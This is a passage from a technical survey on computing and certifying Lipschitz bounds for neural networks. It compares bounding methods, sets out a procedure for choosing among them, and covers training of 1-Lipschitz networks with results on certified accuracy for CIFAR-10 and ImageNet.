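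| No algorithm in time g(d) × Nᶜ, for general networks (Froese and colleagues) or convex ones (Das and colleagues, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana) | W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable | Unaffected |
| Listing all regions or corners is essentially optimal (Froese and colleagues, Das and colleagues) | The hypothesis | Unsupported, but possibly true |

Jordan and Dimakis's result still holds because their translation from graphs to networks does not use the hypothesis. It relies on a theorem about independent sets that David Zuckerman proved assuming only P ≠ NP. The hypothesis would have implied the assumption behind W[1]-hardness, so there is now one less argument for that assumption, but the new algorithm does not refute it.

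The last row covers claims that no algorithm can reduce the exponent of N to something that grows more slowly than d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved a slightly weaker version, with d/log d in place of d. All of these proofs rely on a hypothesis that is now known to be false. Computational Complexity notes, about the hypothesis in general, that this does not make its consequences false. A faster algorithm may exist, but nobody has derived one from the hypothesis's failure.

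The refutation also has no practical use for computing Lipschitz constants. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the running time above starts to differ from trying every possibility only when there are at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Even in theory, the speed-up applies only to 3-SAT and its close relatives. It gives no new speed-up for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating LipMIP's program would probably add too many as well, since real-valued inputs and gradients would have to be represented with true/false variables.

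### What hardness does not rule out

All of these theorems are about the worst case. They show that every fast method fails on some network, and the networks in the proofs encode graph problems in their weights. A trained network may be much easier. Exact solvers finish on small trained networks, and Shi and colleagues' fast bound was exact on one of them at a small radius. For a larger network, sampling can still show that an upper bound is nearly tight, if the largest sampled gradient comes close to it.

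With few inputs, approximation can also take little computation. For convex two-layer networks without biases, one can evaluate f in evenly spaced directions instead of searching for the exact maximum. If some tested direction is within an angle θ of the best one, the largest value found is at least cos θ times the constant. In two dimensions, one of 16 directions is always within 11.25 degrees of the best one, and cos 11.25° is 0.981. For the example with weight vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3), the largest of the 16 values is 4.95. Dividing by 0.981 gives an upper bound of 5.05, and the exact constant is 5. The same 16 directions would give the same guarantee for a two-input network with a million neurons.

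The number of directions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Das and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of inputs and ε is the relative error. For an error of 1%, this factor is 100 with three inputs and 10 billion with eleven. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, the exponent of 1/ε must grow with the number of inputs for any algorithm.

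## Choosing a method by accuracy and cost

No fast method is accurate on every network, so the choice depends on the norm, the region, the size of the network and how tight the bound must be. Direct comparisons help only if all the methods ran on the same network and solved the same problem. Many published comparisons date from before 2025, and newer methods now outperform several of the methods they tested.

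### Errors against the exact constant

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to compute the exact Lipschitz constant, so they could measure true errors. They compared eight methods on two kinds of small ReLU network. The first kind distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s and has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units. They tested it over a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1. The second kind has 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, and they tested it over the whole unit hypercube. The table gives each method's average result as a multiple of the exact constant.

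| Method | Type of result | Digits: multiple | Digits: time | Synthetic data: multiple | Synthetic data: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Lower bound | 0.58 | 0.33 s | 0.67 | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 0.63 | 20.6 s | 1.28 | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 1 | 69 s | 1 | 39 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound | 1.39 | 0.23 s | 4.62 | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | 1.63 | 0.002 s | 4.88 | 0.001 s |
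| LipSDP | Upper bound | 2.14 | 20.6 s | 1.39 | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | Estimate | 2.20 | 0.02 s | 1.99 | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | Upper bound | 3.13 | under 0.001 s | 10.97 | under 0.001 s |

Fast-Lip gave a tighter bound than LipSDP on the digits, but on the synthetic data its bound was 3.5 times as large as LipSDP's. This is probably because the digit bounds covered only a small ball, while the synthetic ones covered a whole hypercube. A larger region leaves more neurons undecided, which loosens Fast-Lip's bound. LipSDP ignores the region, so its bound does not grow with the region's size.

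CLEVER took about 60 times as long as random sampling on the digits and came only slightly closer to the exact value. It was too low there and too high on the synthetic data, so a fixed safety factor could not correct it. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the upper bounds and estimates moved further from the exact constant during training. A method's accuracy on a random network is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a trained one.

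For local bounds in the maximum norm, the linear bound propagation of Shi and colleagues now outperforms Fast-Lip. They tested it on networks with 16 inputs on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. In the five cases where LipMIP finished, with balls of radius up to 0.1, their bound without branching was at most 7.5% above the exact Lipschitz constant. It took 2 to 9 seconds to compute, compared with 7 seconds to nearly 7 minutes for LipMIP. On a four-layer network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, adding branching gave a bound of 12.36 in 16 seconds, while LipMIP took 382 seconds to find the exact value of 12.32.

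### Local bounds for convolutional networks

Exact solvers can't handle convolutional networks of practical size, so the next table compares upper bounds only with each other. The results are from Shi and colleagues and use the maximum norm, averaged over 100 test images, without branching. The times are for linear bound propagation on a single graphics card. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

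| Network | Hidden neurons | Product bound | RecurJac | Linear bound propagation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutions | 9,000 | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions | 54,000 | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions | 94,000 | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
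| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutions | 41,000 | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutions | 44,000 | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

These bounds are up to about 3,500 times smaller than the product bound, but still too large to be useful. With a bound of 18,638, even a margin of 10 certifies a maximum-norm radius of only 0.00027, about a fifteenth of the smallest possible change to a pixel value. The bounds may also still be loose. Branching cut the average for the fully connected MNIST network by 42%, so the 688 in the table was at least 1.7 times the true value.

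### Euclidean bounds for deep networks

In 2024, Xu and Sivaranjani compared global Euclidean Lipschitz bounds on 40 random ReLU networks with 4 inputs, 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer. They ran their own methods, ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast, on a laptop with a 12-core processor and 16 GB of memory. For 20 layers of 100 neurons, the product bound was 0.346. ECLipsE lowered it to 0.276 in 36 seconds, while LipSDP-Neuron took 789 seconds to reach the same value. ECLipsE-Fast gave 0.310 in 0.07 seconds, while LipSDP-Layer took 210 seconds to reach that value. For deep networks, these results give little reason to solve LipSDP as one large program.

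ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. With 50 layers, it took 23 minutes at width 200 and exceeded the 30-minute limit at width 300. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at width 1,000, but its bound was only 9% below the product bound. Syed and Hu's 2025 closed-form formulas improve on ECLipsE-Fast by a few percent, so they are now the better first choice.

These studies usually report a bound as a fraction of the product bound, which measures improvement but not accuracy. Across the random networks, the product bound was 1.2 to 3.8 times as large as ECLipsE's bound, excluding one network whose printed values round to zero. Nobody knows how far these bounds are above the exact Lipschitz constants.

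Xu and Sivaranjani's 2026 test of their local method is more informative. On their 30-layer network, with 128 leaky ReLUs per layer, the gradient norm at the centre of the ball, a lower bound, was 0.0015, while the product bound was 31 billion. For the smallest balls, the two versions of the method that solve semidefinite programs gave upper bounds close to 0.0015.

On larger random networks with ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they report an even bigger gap. For 60 layers of 120 neurons and a ball of radius 1, the accurate version's bound was more than a billion times smaller than LipSDP's. This ratio mostly reflects the difference between local and global bounds, because LipSDP bounds the global constant and this network was probably almost flat inside the ball. They also had to cut the network into ten-layer pieces for LipSDP to finish. The gain was smaller on a trained MNIST network with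 three hidden layers of 128 units and a Jacobian penalty in training, where local bounds gave an average certified radius 6.14 times as large as the product bound did.

### Converting between norms

Comparisons across norms are unreliable because converting a bound can make it much looser. For an input change v with d entries,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖∞.

A Euclidean bound U becomes a maximum-norm bound of √d × U, where d is the number of input dimensions. The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

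How much a Euclidean bound loosens when converted to the maximum norm depends on the gradient. If every pixel has the same influence on the output, the conversion loses nothing. If the output depends on a single pixel, with slope 1, the constant is 1 in both norms, but on MNIST the converted bound is 28. In the other direction, a maximum-norm bound for one output is already a valid Euclidean bound, but it can be up to √d times too large. With k outputs, also measuring the output change in the Euclidean norm can add a factor of √k. Luo and colleagues mark both norms in the constant's subscript, writing K with p → q, which makes mismatches easy to spot.

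LipSDP's figures in the maximum-norm comparisons include this conversion, and Shi and colleagues give them for reference only. Still, the conversion can loosen the bound only slightly. On the digit networks, LipSDP's converted bound averaged only 2.14 times the exact constant, so the steepest gradients must have been spread over many pixels.

Shi and colleagues list a product bound of 181 and a RecurJac bound of 195 for an eight-layer network. The product of the layers' maximum norms cannot be smaller than the RecurJac bound, so the 181 is probably a converted Euclidean bound. For a maximum-norm task, one can compute both the maximum-norm product and the converted Euclidean product and keep the smaller.

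### The methods side by side

In this table, n is the number of layers and m is their width. The last column gives the largest network with a published test result, so it partly reflects which networks researchers chose to test.

| Method | Norm | Region | Guaranteed upper bound | Growth of cost | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients | Any | Either | No, a lower bound | nm² per sample | 50-layer ImageNet network |
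| CLEVER | Any | Local | No | nm² per sample | 121-layer ImageNet network |
| Product bound | Any | Global | Yes, if the layer norms are upper bounds | nm³ with Gram iteration | 50-layer ImageNet network |
| SeqLip | Euclidean | Global | Only with a full search | Exponential in m | AlexNet, with shortcuts |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Euclidean | Global | Yes | n⁴m⁴ | 100 layers of 20, unsplit |
| ECLipsE | Euclidean | Global | Yes | nm⁴ | 50 layers of 200 |
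| ECLipsE-Fast and later formulas | Euclidean | Global | Yes | nm³ | 50 layers of 1,000 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Euclidean | Local | Yes | nm⁴, or nm³ in closed form | 60 layers of 128, 70 layers of 100 |
| Fast-Lip, RecurJac | Any | Local | Yes | Polynomial | Convolutional, 94,000 hidden neurons (RecurJac, reimplemented by Shi and colleagues) |
| Linear bound propagation | Maximum | Local | Yes | Polynomial, exponential with full branching | Convolutional, 94,000 hidden neurons |
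| LipBaB | Euclidean, maximum, 1-norm | Either | Yes, exact | Exponential at worst | 128 hidden neurons, solved exactly |
| LipMIP | Maximum, 1-norm | Local | Yes, exact | Exponential at worst | 128 hidden neurons, solved exactly |

### A procedure

The computation can stop once the bound on the Lipschitz constant is tight enough for the task, which is often long before the constant is known exactly.

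1. Fix the norm and the region, and work out the largest Lipschitz bound the task can accept from the margin and the required radius.
2. Compute the product bound. If it is small enough, stop.
3. Search for steep points with sampled gradients. If one of them exceeds the acceptable bound, stop, because no valid upper bound can be lower.
4. Otherwise, run the cheapest method that could plausibly close the gap.
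5. Keep the smallest upper bound and the largest lower bound found so far. Move to a more expensive method only while the acceptable bound lies between them.

If the search stops at step 3, the remaining options are to shrink the region or the radius, or to retrain the network. The prediction itself may still be stable, and a method that bounds the class scores directly, such as Fast-Lin, can sometimes prove it.

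Past results give a rough idea of what is plausible at step 4. If the product bound is twice the acceptable value, a global semidefinite method may be enough. If it is a thousand times too large, the random-network results suggest that the global semidefinite bound will still be far too large, and a local bound is more likely to work.

For global Euclidean bounds, it makes sense to try the closed-form formulas first, then ECLipsE. For local Euclidean bounds, Xu and Sivaranjani recommend starting with their closed-form version when speed matters and switching to a tighter version if the bound is too loose. Running time grows in proportion to depth, so the time for the first layer can be used to estimate the total. For local maximum-norm bounds, it makes sense to try linear bound propagation before branching. Exact solvers are worth trying when the network has up to about a hundred hidden neurons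 and the region is small.

One of the networks that Shi and colleagues tested illustrates how the steps fit together. It has 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the region is a ball of radius 0.2. LipMIP ran out of time on this ball but found an exact constant of 15.7 for the ball of radius 0.05. The smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so 15.7 is a lower bound for the larger ball. The upper bounds were 33.0 from the product, 32.7 from linear bound propagation with branching and 27.3 from LipSDP. The constant for the larger ball therefore lies between 15.7 and 27.3. If the task requires a bound of 30, the LipSDP result is enough. No method can prove a bound of 15, because the constant is at least 15.7. Whether a bound of 20 holds is still unknown, and cutting the ball into smaller pieces is a sensible next step for checking it.

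### Signs of failure

An upper bound that grows sharply with depth while the sampled gradients stay about the same is probably loose. When Shi and colleagues increased the depth of a network from four layers to eight, RecurJac's bound rose from 14 to 195. Linear bound propagation with branching gave an upper bound of 30.3 for the eight-layer network, so most of the 195 was due to looseness in RecurJac's bound. For the CIFAR-10 networks, going from two convolutions to four raised the linear bound 56-fold, but without a lower bound, we can't tell how much of that increase reflects a larger Lipschitz constant.

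An exact solver stopped early still gives a valid bound, but the bound can be very loose. After 1,000 seconds on the same eight-layer network, LipMIP's upper bound was 18,938, more than 100 times the product bound. If a solver's bound is still above those from faster methods after a few minutes, a longer run may not bring it below them.

Memory problems are easier to predict. For the CIFAR-10 network with four convolutions, LipSDP's matrix would have about 97,000 rows, and storing one dense copy in double precision would take 76 GB. Some programs fail on much smaller networks. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, a 2022 method called GeoLip crashed on a network with 30 layers of 60 neurons. Solvers that cannot use the structure of convolutions have to write them out as full matrices, which takes even more memory.

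If a local bound is no better than a global one, the region is usually too large. Shrinking or dividing the region may help. If the task needs the whole region, a global method will probably give a similar bound for less computation.

An unusually tight bound may also be a sign of an error. In Xu and Sivaranjani's 2024 tables, CPLip, which Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet published in 2020, is the most accurate method on small networks. In all 18 cases with a result, its value is almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's. In the 2026 comparison, however, Combettes and Pesquet's method gives looser bounds than nearly all the others. A stray factor of two in the earlier program would explain both observations and would mean that the earlier values are not valid bounds.

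Two tests that need little computation catch many such errors. The first is whether the upper bound is at least as large as a correctly computed gradient norm at a point in the region. The second is whether the program returns at least 1 for the ramp function, which LipSDP-Network fails to do.

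## Training networks whose Lipschitz bound is known

When no method gives a useful bound on an existing network, the remaining option is to train another one for which a cheap bound is tight. Sometimes only the way the network represents its function has to change. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, the ramp function has a product bound of 2, and no choice of weights lowers it. But the same function equals

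1 − relu(1 − relu(x)).

This deeper network has only weights of 1 and −1, so its product bound is 1, which is exact.

Most work in this area aims for 1-Lipschitz networks, in which every layer has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2. Designers prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, because all their singular values are 1 and they therefore preserve lengths. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm also meets the limit, but the resulting matrix may have singular values of, for example, 1 and 0.1. Such a matrix shrinks most changes, and several such layers together remove most of the differences between inputs and most of the margin. Brau and colleagues distinguish methods that impose the limit through the loss, the formula for the weights, or the optimiser.

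### A penalty on the weights

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty for each weight matrix:

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. With β and the step size both set to 1/2, a gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W by

W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step turns every singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. The steps converge to an orthogonal matrix if all singular values start between 0 and 1.

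During training, however, the classification loss also affects the weights. Suppose a layer has a single weight w, and the classification loss falls by 0.1 for every unit that w grows. With β = 1/2, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel at w = 1.047. The weights of twenty such layers have a product of 2.5, so a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would overstate the radius by a factor of 2.5. The penalty therefore doesn't enforce the constraint exactly. To produce valid certificates, the program must compute upper bounds on the actual layer norms and use their product.

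Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, penalise that product directly:

training loss + λ × ‖Wₙ‖ × ⋯ × ‖W₁‖.

Kuang and colleagues do not aim for a Lipschitz constant of 1. They argue that a network has many equivalent sets of weights, and that the penalty favours those for which the product bound is tight. For example, two linear layers with diagonal matrices (10, 1) and (0.1, 1) together compute the identity, but their product bound is 10. The penalty can bring this down to 1 without changing the function. For deep linear networks that compute the identity, Kuang and colleagues prove that the product is smallest exactly when the singular values of each matrix are all equal.

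They also replace the ReLU, because a unit that is off blocks changes and loosens the bound. Each of their hidden units outputs both cos z and sin z. The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so the pair passes on every change in z without shrinking it.

On MNIST, the penalty lowered the product bound from 187 to 5.69. A search over pairs of inputs found slopes of 59 without the penalty and 5.18 with it. The penalised network's bound is therefore at most 10% too high, and its true Lipschitz constant is at least ten times smaller than the other network's. The test error was 1.70% without the penalty and 1.41% with it. An attack of Euclidean size 0.5 raised these errors to 13.04% and 4.90%, respectively.

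These results show that the product bound need not be loose, but the setting was easy. Even without the penalty, the bound was only 3.2 times the steepest slope found, whereas for deep networks this ratio can be many orders of magnitude. Kuang and colleagues tested classifiers only on MNIST and on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. In their deeper networks, most of the improvement came from the penalty and little from the choice of activation function.

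### A formula for the weights

A parameterisation leaves the optimiser free to choose any parameters θ and computes the weights from them with a formula that yields only permitted matrices. One such formula starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A (it is skew-symmetric), and sets

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ⋯.

Because A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so W = exp(A) is orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has zeros on the diagonal and a and −a off it, and W is a rotation by an angle of a radians. W remains a rotation for any value of a that gradient descent produces.

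A program can compute only finitely many terms of the series. For a = 1, stopping at the A² term gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.12. This matters for skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), which apply the truncated series to convolution kernels. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found that the Lipschitz constant of such layers may exceed 1.

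The Cayley map avoids the series:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For a = 1, this is a rotation through 90 degrees. The map requires a matrix inverse. To make a convolution orthogonal, the program applies the map to the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform, so it computes one inverse per frequency.

Lai and colleagues reduce the size of that inverse with their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer:

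W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If V has half as many columns as rows, the matrix to invert is half as wide as the layer's matrix. One BRO layer can produce only reflections, but two successive reflections can make a rotation, so stacking layers partly offsets this restriction.

Residual layers build the activation function into the formula. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), from Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, computes

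f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ relu(θᵀx + b).

In its simplest form, D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of absolute values in each row of θᵀθ. To see why the constant is at most 1, let Δz = θᵀΔx be the changes entering the relus and Δh the changes leaving them. Expanding the square gives

‖Δf‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ ΔzᵢΔhᵢ/Dᵢ + 4‖θD⁻¹Δh‖².

The choice of D guarantees that the last term is at most 4 Σ Δhᵢ²/Dᵢ. Therefore

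‖Δf‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)/Dᵢ.

Each term of the sum is at least 0, by the same slope inequality that LipSDP uses, so the output never changes by more than the input does. This limit holds for every θ and requires no series or inverse. With one input and θ = 1, the layer computes x − 2 relu(x), which is −|x|.

### Optimising over orthogonal matrices

The optimiser can also keep the weights orthogonal itself. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, do this for networks with up to two billion parameters. Their update starts from an orthogonal W and the gradient G of the loss, takes the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG, and multiplies W by the exponential of a small negative multiple of it:

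W ← W exp(−η × (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2).

For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity, let G have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let η = 0.1. An ordinary gradient step would give a matrix with singular values 1.006 and 0.806. The skew-symmetric part of G has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the update rotates W by 0.1 radians and both singular values stay at 1.

Because each step is small, Hu and colleagues can replace the exponential with its first few terms. For the smallest updates they stop at the squared term, which makes the result too long by a factor of at most 1.0000002 per step. To keep errors from building up, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). Apart from rounding, the constraint is exact after each reset but only approximate between resets. The paper's pseudocode omits the step that takes the skew-symmetric part,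 so if it is followed literally, the matrices will drift much further from orthogonality between resets.

Nobody has found a comparable update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It shifts some channels of the image by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The shifts preserve lengths because pixels wrap around at the edges. Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that a convolution of a single channel preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is correct if the image is at least about twice as wide and as high as the kernel, but it can fail on smaller images. For example, on an image three pixels wide, a row of weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths.

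### What each method costs

The table leaves rounding errors aside.

| Method | Exact limit | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | No | A few correction steps per update |
| SOC (truncated exponential) | Only in the limit of many terms | Several convolutions per layer, also at test time |
| Cayley map | Yes | Fourier transforms and one inverse per frequency |
| BRO | Yes | Fourier transforms and smaller inverses |
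| SLL | Yes | Row sums of θᵀθ |
| LipNeXt | Yes, after each reset | At most five matrix multiplications per update |

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) compared 1-Lipschitz layers on memory, speed and certified accuracy. They found that the residual term in layers like SLL improves performance. They declined to name a single best layer because the choice depends on the memory, time and certified radius that the user needs.

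In a later test by Lai and colleagues, the choice of layer affected memory use much more than accuracy. They put different types of layer into the same architecture and removed layers when the network did not fit into memory. They could keep 12 layers with BRO, SLL or SOC, but only six with the Cayley map and two with LOT, which computes a matrix square root by iteration. On CIFAR-10, with generated images added to the training data, certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. Convolutions with a penalty instead of an exact constraint reached 78.1%.

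### Losses that reward margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can classify every image correctly and still certify almost none of them if the correct class's score is only slightly higher than the next highest. Certifying an image at radius 36/255 requires a lead of 1.414 × 0.141, or 0.2. Ordinary cross-entropy is poorly suited to producing such leads. With two classes, its gradient with respect to the lead is about three quarters as large at a lead of 0.6 as at 0.1, even though 0.6 is already three times the required lead.

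The offset cross-entropy fixes this by subtracting an offset m from the correct class's score and dividing all scores by a temperature t:

loss = t × cross-entropy of softmax((scores − m on the correct class) / t).

A natural offset is the required lead, here 0.2. With t = 0.1, the example with a lead of 0.6 gets about a fortieth of the push the other example gets. A higher temperature keeps pushing examples well beyond the required lead, which improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed a version of this loss in 2018, and Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert later added the temperature.

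GloRo, the training method of Leino and colleagues, gives the network an extra class that stands for "not certified". In its simplest form, the score of this class is the best rival's score plus 1.414 Lε, where ε is the required radius. Suppose that L = 1, the correct class scores 1.0 and the best rival scores 0.7. At radius 36/255, the extra class scores 0.9, which is below 1.0, so the image is certified. If the rival scored 0.85, the extra class would score 1.05 and the image would not be certified. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one. Since GloRo computes L from the current weights, training can lower the loss by increasing the correct class's lead or by reducing L, and no layer needs a fixed Lipschitz limit.

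Huang and colleagues showed in 2021 that a local bound can replace L in this kind of training. For each image, they find the units whose output is constant throughout the surrounding ball and delete the corresponding rows and columns before computing the layer norms. For the ramp network between 0.2 and 0.8, the second unit is always off, and deleting it lowers the product bound from 2 to 1. They also cap each ReLU at a learned threshold, so that its output is constant above the cap as well as below zero. The ramp function is a ReLU capped at 1. Their method achieved higher clean and certified accuracy than training with global bounds, but they must compute a separate bound for each test image.

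Lai and colleagues address a different problem. Some earlier losses reward every increase in the lead, however large it already is. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge all its leads at once, so this spends capacity on images that are already safe. Their network, BRONet, uses an annealed loss, with p as the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature:

loss = −t × (1 − p)^β × ln p.

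The middle factor reduces the loss on examples with large leads. With β = 2, the loss at p = 0.9 is 1/164 of the loss at p = 0.5, compared with about 1/7 for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with the annealed loss, 0.275 with a loss that rewards every increase, and 0.258 with cross-entropy.

Lai and colleagues' supporting theorem is less convincing than these measurements. Under the theorem, the training loss must be at least the test error minus a term for the network's capacity. This is an ordinary generalisation bound rearranged, and it rules out a small training loss only if the test error is already known to be large.

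### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

All accuracies below are percentages, and the radii are Euclidean.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
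| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported |

When the two networks are about the same size and train without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius is only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's. Most of LipNeXt's advantage comes from its size, which is practical because its updates take little compute. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, an ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. Part of this speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, which makes rounding errors larger.

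Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for ImageNet at radius 1. It certified 22.4% of the test images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, but its clean accuracy was only 41.0%. Randomised smoothing, whose guarantee is statistical, is still well ahead on this dataset, since Cohen and colleagues had already used it to certify 49% at radius 0.5 in 2019.

### Which functions a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

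A Lipschitz limit on the whole function does not rule out good classifiers, because dividing all the scores of a Lipschitz classifier by its constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. In these networks, however, each layer has to respect the limit separately, which may prevent them from representing some functions with a constant of 1.

The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but writing it as relu(x) + relu(−x) gives a product bound of 2. Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proved in 2019 that no ReLU network, however deep, can represent |x| if each weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. For such a network to have slope 1 or −1 almost everywhere, no relu can reduce the norm of the gradient during backpropagation. Every unit in the last hidden layer with a non-zero output weight must therefore be on at almost every input. These units act as linear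 functions, so the last two weight matrices merge into one. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the whole network is linear, so it cannot represent |x|.

Other activation functions avoid the problem. With absolute values as activations, the ramp function is

(|x| − |x − 1| + 1)/2,

which needs only one hidden layer. The layer norms are √2 and 1/√2, so the product bound is exactly 1. GroupSort, which sorts the hidden values within small groups, also loses no length, and MaxMin is the version with groups of two. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with limited weight norms can approximate any scalar Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Their theorem uses maximum norms, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm, which most certificates use.

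ReLUs can also work in a residual layer such as SLL, which can use them to compute −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Davide Murari, Takashi Furuya and Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region. This covers classifiers with two classes, but the question is open for functions with several outputs. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them or how large the network must be.

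Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, proposed a more expressive activation to replace MaxMin. The thesis *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* reports that this kind of theoretical improvement barely raised the performance of robust classifiers, and concludes that something else limits performance.

### Constraint, data or loss

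Training data has the largest measured effect. Adding four million images from an image-generating diffusion model raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at radius 36/255. On ImageNet, two million generated images added 3.1 points. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points. Four million extra images make the set 81 times as large, which is more than six doublings. At 5 points per doubling, BRONet's accuracy would have exceeded 100%, so either the trend flattens or generated images help much less than real ones, and probably both.

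The loss had a smaller effect. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues started from LiResNet and changed one thing at a time. The annealed loss added 1.3 points at radius 36/255, while a different pooling layer and the BRO layers added 0.5 each. But the loss also determines at which radius the network does well. Without generated images, a network of almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) that Prach and Lampert trained in 2022 certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, more than BRONet or LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. A higher score at one radius can therefore come from the loss settings as much as from a better network.

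It is harder to measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy, and the evidence has changed with network size. Prach and Lampert wrote in 2023 that 1-Lipschitz networks seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it, which suggests that either the constraint limits them or the networks are too small. Hu and colleagues had the opposite problem on CIFAR-10. As they enlarged LipNeXt, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, until they added generated images. On ImageNet, which has far more training images, certified accuracy was still rising at two billion parameters. This suggests that data is now the tighter limit on CIFAR-10 and that model size still matters on ImageNet.

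Some of the gap would remain with any training method. The thesis on robust image classification shows that one can train very accurate classifiers using only the directions in which the images hardly vary. An ordinary network can use these faint signals, but an attacker can erase them with a small change, so a robust network has to do without them. Networks trained only to resist attacks, with no Lipschitz limit and no certificate, also fall short. Brau and colleagues cite one that used 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with a predicted ceiling of about 90%. The 74% figure is not directly comparable with the certified ones because it is for attacks whose size is measured in the maximum norm.

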